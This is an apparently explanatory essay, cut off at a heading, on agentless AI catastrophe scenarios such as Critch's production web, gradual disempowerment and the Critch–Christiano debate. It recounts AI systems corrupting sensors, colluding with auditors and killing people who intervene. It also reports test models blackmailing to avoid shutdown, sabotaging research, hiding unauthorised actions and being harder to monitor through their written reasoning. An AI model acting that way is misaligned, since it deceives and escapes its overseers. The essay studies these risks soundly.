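# Choosing interventions against AI failure when there is no adversary to defeat

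## How AI could fail catastrophically with no single culprit

An agentless failure is a catastrophe caused by a process that no single person, company or AI system directs. Most research on catastrophic risk from AI has concerned harm with a culprit, either people who use AI as a weapon or an AI system that seizes power to pursue goals its makers never intended. A smaller group of researchers thinks the main danger may be ordinary competition. Companies and governments each hand a little more of their work to AI, usually for sensible reasons, and together these decisions produce a world that people no longer control and perhaps cannot survive in.

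Harm without a culprit has already happened on a small scale. *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI (Critch and Russell, 2023), cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. By its account, no one in particular was primarily responsible. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. The crash is decent evidence that automated systems can do harm together without anyone directing them, but it is not evidence that such harm can become permanent. The case for permanent harm rests only on arguments and imagined scenarios, though some of these are quite detailed.

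If the scenarios are right, AI could fail catastrophically through a process that continues no matter who takes part in it. It is much less obvious what to do about such a process than about a hostile AI system, which engineers can retrain or switch off, at least in principle, or a terrorist, whom police can arrest.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, named such processes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. An agent here is anything that makes decisions and acts on them, such as a person, a company or an AI system.

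Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front may change several times along the way. Whoever is in front takes more responsibility for the route, while those at the back mostly follow.

Someone who wants to keep one member of the group away from that restaurant could talk to her alone, but would have to persuade her to leave her friends and then to stay away while they walk on. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else. Critch suspects that some of the processes by which AI could cause human extinction are similar, in that aligning or shutting down a particular system or company would not stop them and might even be harder than changing the structure around them. He offers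 no proof, and claims only that this may be true of some processes.

Critch reasons that a robust process probably has some control loop keeping it on course, as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. For the walkers, the loop is the pull of the group. In a market, it is competition, which rewards firms that produce faster and removes slower ones. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept, explained it in terms of roles in a comment written as tkgilbert. In his account, the market as a whole explains the outcome much better than what a particular firm does. This includes whether the market has monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators.

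RAAPs need not be harmful. Critch endorsed a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition to supply AI regulation, which he saw as an attempt to start a process that would protect society. He did not claim to have discovered harmful RAAPs, and pointed to earlier work by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2016 about an "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans and gradually come to disregard human values, and by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who wrote about "structural" risks from AI. He complained that there was almost no overlap between the researchers who thought technically about extinction risk and those who thought technically about processes of this kind.

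### The production web

In Critch's main illustration, a fictional story about companies, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms turn it into "management assistants", software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly, and they allow it to. Companies that hold back fall behind, which pushes nearly every industry to adopt the software, in some cases at every level up to the chief executive.

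The most automated companies can negotiate faster and handle more deals at once. They begin to trade heavily among themselves: firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything from the right inputs. Together they eventually produce everything they need, forming a "production web" that can keep going with no outside input. One member develops an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

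For a while people benefit, because the web sells them plenty of goods at very low prices. But the low prices also make the companies harder to regulate. Critch has in mind antitrust law that relies on a consumer welfare standard, which is hard to use against a company that keeps giving consumers more for less. Meanwhile the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Loosely speaking, each company maximises production in its sector, but its actual objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned during the early boom. Even the boards of directors become unsure whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it.

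By the time people are certain that something has gone wrong, the web's facilities are everywhere and well defended, and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies can now produce without keeping humans content. Farmland, drinking water and finally atmospheric oxygen, all of which people need and machines do not, dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

Critch and Russell retold the story two years later and boiled it down to four steps:

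1. AI spreads during a period when it really does help its users.
2. Control passes gradually from people to AI, because institutions gain by working faster internally and by dealing with other institutions that are just as fast.
3. People fail to agree on when, and by how much, to slow this down.
4. Once the automated companies can supply one another, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being.

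They compare the growing dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. In their version, people could still survive. At best, they would manage to organise a late shutdown and then live through decades of economic dislocation, with deprivation and possibly famine.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, coding assistants arrive before management software, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate to keep up with the flow of transactions, and regulators respond by demanding detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their aims will benefit society. Society seems to handle the problem fairly well until some countries loosen their rules to attract production-web companies and their economies boom. Stricter countries must then follow or fade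 in importance. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find no way to do it short of civil war.

There is also a fast version, which becomes irreversible after about a year and a half. It involves decentralised autonomous organisations, which are software that makes and carries out deals without human management. By day 150 they have business arrangements with almost every major company. They give away thousands of houses, which wins over most of the public, and in the second year they begin covering the planet with factories that build more factories.

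Every version ends with human extinction, but Critch wrote all the endings, so their agreement does not make extinction any more probable. The retelling does make his claim more exact, which is that the outcome depends on the competitive pressure to produce, and hardly at all on which jobs go first or on whether old institutions modernise or get bypassed. One reviewer, who admired the post enough to assign it to everyone he mentored, pointed out that nearly all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy will always make the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers can revolt.

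### Why the choice of intervention changes

If something like the production web came about, Critch thinks two explanations of the result would both be correct. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents each played a significant part, and none was primarily responsible. In the agent-agnostic explanation, pressure to increase production created processes that first removed humans from control and then drove them extinct. He compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body without contradicting each other.

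The two explanations lead to different remedies, however. People who focus on the agents will try to fix or stop the systems, for example by giving every AI system and company a strong preference against pushing humans aside. Those who focus on the process will try to weaken whatever keeps it going. For the production web, that means reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing demonstrably more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch calls these interventions "complementary" and arguably both necessary. He concedes that nobody has yet worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable in any given industry.

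Reducing competitive pressure is attractive because it requires less foresight. A law against automated management would do little in the version where engineers go first, and a programme to modernise the banks is already part of the version where the banks adapt. Weaker competition would slow every version. But the same competition produces the cheap goods, so weakening it means losing some of them in every possible future, including those that would have turned out fine.

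A second story of Critch's, about war, shows how keeping a human in the loop, a popular safeguard, can fail. Two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens total annihilation in response to an attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. Everybody dies whether retaliation is automatic or left to human officers, because the officers have false information and public orders to retaliate. More reliable detectors would lower the odds of this war, and so would a relationship between the countries that did not rest on mutual threats, so a sensible government would want both.

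Researchers, money and political attention are scarce, so the choice among remedies depends on their marginal value, meaning how much one more unit of work on each would reduce the risk, given the work already under way. Two people can agree that the remedies are complementary and still disagree completely about what the next hundred researchers should do.

Critch later estimated the likelihood of two routes to catastrophe in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He put the chance of extinction through loss of control over one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems at around 35%. By AGI he means AI that can eventually do every part of human labour on request. He gave a further 50% to a slower route, in which humanity survives the arrival of AGI and then gradually cedes the Earth to it. By then he called the slow route "industrial dehumanization",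 and he had added to his account a minority of perhaps 1 to 10% of people who would knowingly tolerate it. These figures are one researcher's judgement and come from no model that others could check. In choosing what to work on, he considered how neglected each danger was as well as how large, and he thought the faster one already had far more people working on it than when he started.

### Gradual disempowerment

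The production web is mostly about business, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems could not run without human work and thought. As AI becomes a more competitive substitute for people in one role after another, that dependence fades, and institutions lose much of their reason to keep humans flourishing. Losses of influence in one area then speed up losses elsewhere, for instance when companies spend their growing wealth on shaping law and public opinion. This can happen without any AI system plotting it. The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably, and even grow richer, while their share of influence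 shrinks until they no longer steer events. It could also be absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot command enough resources to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and they count that as an existential catastrophe even if people can still meet their basic needs.

The idea has spread quickly. Kulveit and colleagues published a conference version at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios but treats them as a new class of risk model, separate from older accounts of sudden takeover. CBS News brought the idea to a general audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

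### Alignment, bargaining and leverage

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". The "you" is the system's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. When there is one system and one principal, researchers also call this "single-single alignment". The definition doesn't require the system to be competent. A shopping assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly thinks its owner wants them still counts as aligned, even if the owner wanted oranges. The definition also leaves out everyone except the principal, so an aligned system could serve a company's board faithfully and do great damage to the company's neighbours. People disagree about whether the systems in the production web are aligned in this sense, and much of the disagreement about remedies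 starts there.

A company may lose performance, speed or money by using an aligned AI system instead of a less aligned one. Suppose an automated purchasing manager stops every evening so that the directors can review its decisions and correct its course. The company loses business during those hours to a competitor that has dropped its check-ins and closes deals all night. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, calls this kind of loss the "alignment tax" and discusses two ways to reduce it. Researchers can design algorithms that are easier to align, or they can find ways to align existing algorithms without giving up much of what the algorithms can do. Reducing the tax weakens the competitive pressure to cut corners, and a tax close to zero removes it.

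Suppose next that every board in the industry would gladly keep its evening check-ins as long as its rivals kept theirs. If the boards cannot reach an agreement, or cannot trust one another to stick to it, they may all drop the check-ins and regret it. This is a bargaining failure, an outcome that every party dislikes and that an agreement could have prevented. The parties need not be foolish or ill-intentioned. Sometimes competition law is an obstacle, since it limits what rival companies may agree on.

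Human leverage is the power people hold because economies and states need their labour, taxes, consent or service. A government that relies on income tax and citizen soldiers has to keep its citizens productive and reasonably willing, whatever its leaders think of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented. People could lose this leverage and still keep formal rights such as their votes and shares, but it is an open question how long those would be worth anything.

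### Four positions on what to do first

Among people who have thought about these scenarios, four positions compete:

- Christiano and others would align individual AI systems first, because a system that honestly serves its principal should warn of an approaching disaster and help to prevent it.
- Critch sees more value in coordination and regulation, since companies already have commercial reasons to make their AI obedient and far weaker ones to agree on slowing down.
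- Kulveit and colleagues want to protect human economic and political leverage directly, on the view that well-aligned individual systems will not keep whole societies working for people.
- Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, would put AI takeover and human power grabs first, because the versions of gradual disempowerment he finds convincing either depend on misaligned AI or end in power concentration, with control passing to a small group of people.

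## The case for aligning individual AI systems first

In the production web scenario, companies run by AI destroy the people who own them. Christiano thought this was a strange thing for well-aligned systems to do. Competition explains why the companies produce so much, but not why their shareholders end up with nothing and then die. He concluded that something must have gone wrong inside the individual systems, and that preventing it would also prevent the catastrophe.

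Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, and Carl Shulman, who has long written about risks from AI, took much the same view of Critch's stories. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, later applied it to gradual disempowerment, provided that aligned systems cost little more to use than misaligned ones. Christiano argues that intent alignment would be enough to stop a catastrophe like the production web, and that working on it is the easiest way to make progress. He still thinks AI would pose many existential risks even if every system were intent-aligned.

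### The production web with aligned chief executives

Suppose every automated chief executive in Critch's story is trying to do what its shareholders want. The early steps of the story would hardly change, because shareholders like profits. An aligned company would still automate its management, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as it could. Christiano accepts all of this but asks where the profits go. An aligned company would hand them over when its shareholders asked.

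The trouble starts with the companies' opaque objectives, which are left over from the early boom. Christiano read Critch's description of these objectives as a direct statement that the companies were misaligned. Critch said he would have called the companies "imperfectly aligned", but he accepted "misaligned".

Later the directors can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. An aligned chief executive would explain the situation to them and want their help, because a disaster for the shareholders is a disaster by its own standards. The AI systems may be no better than the directors at seeing the trend, but Christiano found it hard to say why that would be.

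Then the companies stop benefiting people. One possible explanation is that the aligned chief executives handed their jobs to misaligned successors, but that is another alignment failure. Another is that any company that spends money on people loses to its rivals. Christiano questioned what such a company gives up, since it could accumulate resources in nearly the same way as a ruthless competitor and still let its shareholders decide what to do with them. He thinks the cost of keeping people safe in the meantime is tiny, and much of his disagreement with Critch is about how large that cost is.

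Finally, the farmland, water and oxygen run out, but machines are still building factories and supplying electricity. If those machines were aligned, they would put at least as much effort into keeping their owners supplied with air.

Critch replied that alignment would have been lost gradually by then. Automated companies would easily agree on simple objectives, such as producing more, but fail to agree on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. Inside each company, the parts best at dealing with other companies would grow until they dominated it. Each board would approve every small step while wishing the other boards would stop.

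Christiano asked for a concrete example. He wanted to know why the Chinese and American widget industries would cooperate with each other better than the two countries do. American firms that gave their know-how to Chinese rivals would do worse than firms that sold it, and selling it is also better for the United States. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. They might, but their owners would gain too, so such a deal doesn't explain how the owners lose everything.

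Greenblatt's version depends less on chief executives. He expects powerful people to ask AI systems where a proposed way of running a company or a government would lead, and to reject it if the honest answer is that they would all lose control. They don't have to be public-spirited or agree with one another, since shareholders, directors and officials each want to keep their own power. They could even let AI make nearly all the decisions, provided that people still decide how to spend the profits. Greenblatt admits that the argument could fail, because everyone's pursuit of power could in principle do so much damage to everyone else that no human keeps much power, but he has not seen a plausible account of how that would happen.

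Shulman thinks competition is dangerous mainly because it tempts people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom. He thinks most of the risk would be removed by reasonably effective alignment methods, meaning ones that produce systems that try to help and do not lie to their principals or kill them. He believes this partly because honest AI advisers would warn the few governments able to force a slowdown.

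### Asking aligned systems to design the cooperation

Kosoy granted that AI systems might cause bad outcomes even if each worked faithfully for its own user, just as fishing fleets can empty a shared sea when each catches as much as it can. Better design might prevent this, but she argued that people need not work out the design themselves. Once they have aligned systems that are bad at cooperating, they can ask those systems to design ones that are good at it. The systems would also have a reason to change themselves, as long as each saw even a small chance that the others would do the same.

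Even a small chance that the other side will cooperate could be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a system can adopt the rule "cooperate only with those that verifiably follow this rule". Adopting it lowers the system's utility by *c*, mutual cooperation adds *G*, and the other side adopts the rule with probability *p*. Adopting the rule is worthwhile whenever *pG* > *c*. If *G* is a thousand times *c*, any probability above 0.1% is enough. The argument depends on verification, because a system that can't check what the other side is doing risks exploitation, and its loss would then no longer be small. Kosoy herself called the reduction of cooperation to alignment plausible and said it needed more research.

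Shulman agreed with her about delegation. He doubted that technical research on cooperation among AI systems was particularly useful, because smart, aligned systems could do that research later. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI. His argument is a good reason to put alignment research ahead of research on how AI systems bargain, but not ahead of agreements among developers, who have to reach them without the future systems' help.

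Delegation also requires competence, which intent alignment does not include. A defender of Kulveit's position pointed out that companies might build AI that is excellent at profitable tasks but still poor at messy research problems, such as how to keep a civilisation under human control. Another critic rewrote Critch's war story with honest AI systems. In this version, two governments hand military decisions to systems that are well-meaning but bad at bargaining. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats and sincerely assure their leaders that the threats are safe. A crisis then triggers the threats too quickly for anyone to intervene.

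Shulman thought it unlikely that leaders would hand over control so completely to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI capable enough to control nuclear weapons should be decent at forecasting the risk. The critic was less sure, because leaders might see a system excel at many other tasks and assume it was good at forecasting too, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Shulman's reply seems stronger for the slow versions of the production web, where people would have years to notice bad forecasts, than for a war that is over in minutes.

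There is now some evidence that AI agents can do a limited kind of alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery of users. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and kept adjusting it to improve scores on publicly available safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting from the humans' ideas did not improve the agents' results.

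Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because researchers can use a benchmark to test whether a fix works. They cite a warning that automated research could be dangerous where only fallible human judgement can catch its mistakes. Designing cooperation among rival companies or states relies on that judgement, since nobody has a benchmark for whether a treaty will still hold in twenty years.

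### A similar catastrophe told as an alignment failure

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published his own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In it, AI systems learn to pursue what training rewarded, but people have rewarded the wrong thing. The failure is called "outer" because it lies in what the training process rewards.

The story begins with a boom in which machine learning systems run factories, design robots, choose investments and help the American military decide which drones to buy. Soon people can no longer tell whether a factory design is good by looking at it, so they judge designs by their results. The products sell, account balances rise, and the cities stay safe in war games.

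Early embarrassments include an AI financial adviser that puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory that colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city on condition that the enemy corrupts the messages coming out of it so that everything appears fine.

People respond sensibly by penalising the systems for any fraud that comes to light later, adding cameras and auditing the auditors. When anonymous drones threaten to steal, kidnap and extort, governments bring in rules that make someone answerable for each attack. The rules work, although nobody really understands them. Each fix trains the systems to produce outcomes that still look good after a longer delay and a closer inspection, but the systems never learn to aim for outcomes that are actually good.

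Meanwhile, the automated economy grows too complicated to inspect. Someone can take a factory apart and trace its components through the supply chain without learning whether it makes widgets or weapons. People train AI watchdogs to look for danger, but a watchdog rewarded for finding frightening things will always find some, and in time the public stops listening. Eventually, machines corrupt the sensors so that the cameras show a perfect world, seize the data centres, and permanently fill the training records with good results. They stop or kill any humans who try to intervene.

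Much of Christiano's story could come from Critch, including the boom, the dependence, the incomprehensible supply chains and the fear of falling behind China. But Christiano said that every machine in it was misaligned, and he could point to the decisions that made each one misaligned. The financial adviser could predict that its client would object to the Ponzi scheme. The machines that built the sensors added weaknesses nobody wanted. Aligned watchdogs would have explained the danger as well as they could and suggested policies to avoid it. In his account, the systems were trying to make things look good and succeeded, rather than trying to help people and getting in each other's way.

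The story also describes a failure to coordinate. For a long time, people could still shut down the new economy, but no country would do it alone because each feared becoming militarily irrelevant. One researcher who reviewed the two stories together thought that solving either alignment or coordination would make both stories implausible. He leaned towards alignment as the better target for technical researchers, but thought it mattered more which problem a given person found interesting.

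In Christiano's story, which he did not offer as a forecast, alignment is harder than he expected and society handles AI more competently than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The transition takes about three years, which he thought was a bit fast, and he said a much slower one would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. Like Critch, he chose how his story ends. The story makes it believable that misaligned systems could produce something like the production web, but it is not evidence that aligned systems could not.

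### What counts as aligned

Critch objected that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He preferred to treat it as a matter of degree, because researchers will probably make systems more aligned without ever making them perfectly so. A tiny shortfall can matter. One multiplied by itself a million times is still one, but

0.9999^(10^6) = e^(10^6 × ln 0.9999) ≈ e^(−100.005) ≈ 3.7 × 10^(−44),

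which is about 4 in 10^44.

Suppose AI systems make a million decisions, each with a 99.99% chance of being acceptable. Multiplying those chances together gives the chance that every decision is acceptable only if the failures are independent. If the systems are copies with the same flaw, so that they all fail together or not at all, the chance of no failure stays at 99.99%. Failure is then much less likely, but much worse if it happens because every decision fails at once. Even with independent failures, only about a hundred of the million decisions would be bad on average, and an economy can withstand that if people notice and repair them. Critch's number leads to a catastrophe only if a single failure is fatal or small losses keep adding up with nothing to reverse them.

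Critch considered one possibility that could reverse them: systems that start close enough to alignment might correct themselves and move closer. He doubted that many systems would start close enough, or that anyone could define perfect alignment without considering what other people were bargaining for.

Christiano was willing to discuss degrees of alignment, but he didn't think the systems in the production web were anywhere near 0.9999. They fail to deliver real resources to their shareholders, so they are not even approximately aligned with them. This seems right as a reading of the story, but it doesn't settle what would happen in a world full of systems that were very nearly aligned.

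Critch then explained how an obedient system could become less aligned. At first, the directors' corrections keep the automated chief executive close to what they want. Then the boards fail to agree to keep their check-ins, and each board cancels its own to keep up with the others. The system may warn its directors that its decisions will suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Critch considers the system highly aligned in the sense that it follows the board's instruction to go faster.

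Christiano called such a system clearly misaligned. Standard examples of what alignment research is supposed to prevent include a system that keeps its principals happy from day to day while drifting further from what they really want, and one that behaves well only when somebody can check, knowing that its unchecked actions will get people killed.

Critch and Christiano are partly talking about different mistakes. A loyal chief executive that meets its board less often will know less about what the directors want, and may choose a supplier they would have rejected, but it will still know that they want to stay alive. Less frequent meetings therefore explain a growing number of disappointments much better than they explain extinction. Critch's argument is strongest where the system clearly warns of disaster and the board presses on because its rivals are doing the same. That system is aligned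 by Christiano's definition, but the directors have no agreement with the other boards.

Another participant in the debate suspected that Critch and Christiano had different check-ins in mind. If a small team can correct a system in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and rules that protect the check-ins might keep it safe indefinitely. If correcting it takes a large share of the effort it took to train, it was badly misaligned to begin with. The participant guessed that Critch expects check-ins to stay easy but become too slow for the market, while Christiano expects them to become harder as AI grows more capable. In Christiano's story, people try permanent vigilance, and it works until they can no longer understand what they are checking.

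### Systems that serve institutions

Kulveit doubts that "whatever the principal wants" will usually mean what a person wants. Companies, states and other organisations develop and deploy most AI, and they tend to preserve themselves. He argues that people could lose their influence even if AI systems serve these organisations faithfully, because the organisations are much less aligned with people than they seem.

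He thinks this is true even of top leaders. A prime minister or chief executive has some freedom, but uses much of it to keep the state powerful or the company growing, and receives status and money in return. Most such leaders sincerely believe they are doing what is best. A critic of Christiano's made the related point that companies usually aim to raise their share price, which is not the same as benefiting their shareholders, who may also have to drink water that the company pollutes.

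Greenblatt agreed that it would be dangerous to align every AI system as closely as possible to, for example, a charity's written mission. But he doesn't expect the people in charge to do this, because they would be giving up their own power. He expects them to insist on AI that is honest with them, and to have their own AI representatives. If a few organisations did run out of control, the rest of society could take them to court.

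Kulveit imagined how that honest advice might go. A worried citizen asks an AI system whether people are losing control. It politely confirms that they are, and says that only a massive reform of government would help. It then says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and its overseers are watching, and offers mental health advice instead.

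Greenblatt's argument is fairly convincing for people who already control something, because they can change the instructions. It offers much less to everyone else, and Greenblatt admits that the typical person should not find his view reassuring. He argues that some humans would keep control and could keep the rest alive using few of their resources, and he worries about small groups using AI to seize power. If he is right, alignment would prevent the ending of Critch's story, but not necessarily a very bad distribution of power.

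### Principals who are unwise

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was torn on this debate. Part of him agreed with Christiano that people don't want disasters and would ask their AI systems how to avoid them. But he also proposed a more pessimistic "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not create new wisdom. People who avoid unwelcome questions would get assistants that helped them keep doing so.

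This matters because Christiano tends to reason that if the shareholders end up dead, their systems can't have been doing what they wanted. Byrnes thinks this inference fails when people want incompatible things. A director may want to survive but also want, right now, to avoid causing trouble or giving up a cherished belief. No assistant can satisfy all of these wishes, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that it ignored them. The assistant can also affect which wish prevails. If a plan has one good consequence and one bad one, the director's preference may depend on which one the assistant describes more vividly.

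An obvious answer is to build assistants that give more weight to survival than to comfortable beliefs. Byrnes thought that might work, but the wisdom would then come from the developers, who decide which of the user's preferences should count. People who are not yet wise would also have to choose such an assistant over a more flattering one. If it is designed to change people's minds, they are less able to correct it, so the developers have to get it right the first time.

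Kulveit has a similar worry about asking AI to work out what people would want after long reflection. He thinks a process that starts from conflicting values could end up almost anywhere. But he conceded that existing AI systems already do a good deal of this, sometimes with surprisingly sane results. Another participant suggested ordering AI not to follow such reasoning to any conclusion that gets its users killed.

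It may also be enough for only some people to follow good advice. A defender of Greenblatt's view borrowed an argument from Christiano about people who care little for the long term. Suppose misaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it gaining influence over the future, while humans have 99% and spend a tenth of that. The AI ends up with 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the influence. That is a serious loss, but it happens once, and humans keep the rest. Similarly, people who ignored good advice would lose influence, while those who followed it would keep theirs. If only 1% of people followed it, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, which the defender did not count as total loss of control. The objection is therefore more worrying to someone who cares how many people share in the future than to someone who only wants some humans to remain in charge.

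### Alignment methods in 2026

All of this assumes that researchers can build AI systems that try to do what their principals want. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

The most detailed recent evidence concerns a failure that Anthropic found in models from across the industry. In fictional tests, models pursuing a goal sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that misbehaved in 22% of such tests.

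Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test. The rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it down to about 1%. They then tried examples less like the test, in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. These worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better, since without that step the rate was 19%.

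The advice also improved the model's behaviour on a broader audit, which matters more than the score on the original test. Training directly on scenarios like those in the test improved the score but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Anthropic had used that method on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This is a small, real example of Christiano's worry about the automated chief executive, that a system could satisfy the people checking it and behave worse elsewhere.

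These results are encouraging because they show that some training carries over to situations it did not cover. But the tests are short and fictional, and passing them is very different from running a company faithfully for ten years. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives a more sober view from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models. He writes that developers increasingly need to look inside models to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it as it happens and anticipate how training will affect their alignment. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

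Checking on the systems may be getting harder too. Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. His team now prioritizes methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Until such methods are reliable, people who depend on a model's written reasoning could learn less from each check, even if they check just as often.

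## The case for coordination and regulation

Critch expects companies to work hard on alignment without being urged, because AI that ignores its instructions is of little use to them. He told Christiano he would steer more researchers towards alignment if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want, but he did not expect that to happen. Companies have much less reason to negotiate a slower pace with their rivals. He therefore thinks agreement among the people who deploy AI is scarcer than obedient AI, and that the next capable researcher should help produce that agreement.

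He had in mind a newcomer who would otherwise spend a career making AI more powerful, and was not asking Christiano to change jobs. Christiano answered that the companies in the production web *are* trying to make their systems obey, and failing. This is a fair point, since companies mostly have an incentive to prevent failures that they can see and that will soon cost them money. They have less incentive to prevent a failure in which a system pleases a company's directors for ten years and then ruins them. But even if the companies need outside help with alignment, they could also need help reaching an agreement.

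### The check-in game

Suppose two companies run on AI management software, and each board must decide whether to keep its evening check-ins. The numbers below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and company A's result comes first.

| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps check-ins** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops check-ins** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops them, A gets 2 by dropping and 1 by keeping. Dropping is better for A either way, so game theorists say it "dominates" keeping. B reasons the same way, so both companies drop their check-ins and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. This prisoner's dilemma is the simplest form of Critch's bargaining failure.

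A government could fine any company that drops its check-ins. Let the fine be *p* and the chance of getting caught *q*, so that dropping costs *qp* on average. Dropping then yields 4 − *qp* against a rival that keeps its check-ins and 2 − *qp* against one that doesn't. Keeping still yields 3 and 1, so it dominates whenever

*qp* > 1.

If inspectors catch one offence in four, the fine has to exceed 4, which is more than the company earns in its best outcome. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 10. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond some point a bigger fine won't help and the government has to improve its inspections.

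Cheaper check-ins can do the same job. Suppose better tools let directors review a day's decisions in minutes, which raises the payoff from keeping check-ins by *s* whatever the rival does. Keeping dominates without any fine if *s* is above 1, and with a fine it dominates if

*s* + *qp* > 1.

With *s* at 0.6 and inspectors who catch one offence in four, the fine has to exceed only 1.6, rather than 4 as before. Alignment research that lowers the cost of supervision therefore makes a law about supervision easier to enforce. Much of the argument between Critch and Christiano is about which of these terms one additional researcher could change more.

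Suppose company B operates from a country with no such law and drops its check-ins. If A faces an average fine of 1.5, it gets 1 by keeping its check-ins and 0.5 by dropping them, so it obeys. But B gets 4, and in a real market it would use the difference to take A's customers. Before long the law would protect check-ins only at a company with few customers left. A's government can foresee this, and repealing the law would raise A's payoff from 1 to 2. Even if the foreign government had a law of its own, repeal would raise A's payoff from 3 to 4. The two governments are now in the same position as the boards were, which is roughly what happens in the version of the production web where countries loosen their rules to attract business.

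If check-ins become cheap enough that *s* is above 1 for everybody, the foreign company will keep its check-ins too because it earns more that way, without the treaty that a fine would need. That would be a strong argument for putting alignment first if researchers could be confident of lowering the cost that far.

Real boards also make this decision repeatedly. Suppose each of the two boards keeps its check-ins until it sees the other drop them, then drops its own permanently. A board that cheats gains 1 in the first quarter and loses 1 in every later quarter. If it values each quarter at a fraction *d* of the one before, its loss is *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, or *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least as large as the gain when *d* is at least one half. Most companies value the next quarter at more than half of the current one, so two boards that could watch each other might keep their check-ins without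 a law. The threat is much weaker with forty rivals, or when a company can hide for years that it has dropped its check-ins.

### What Critch would fund

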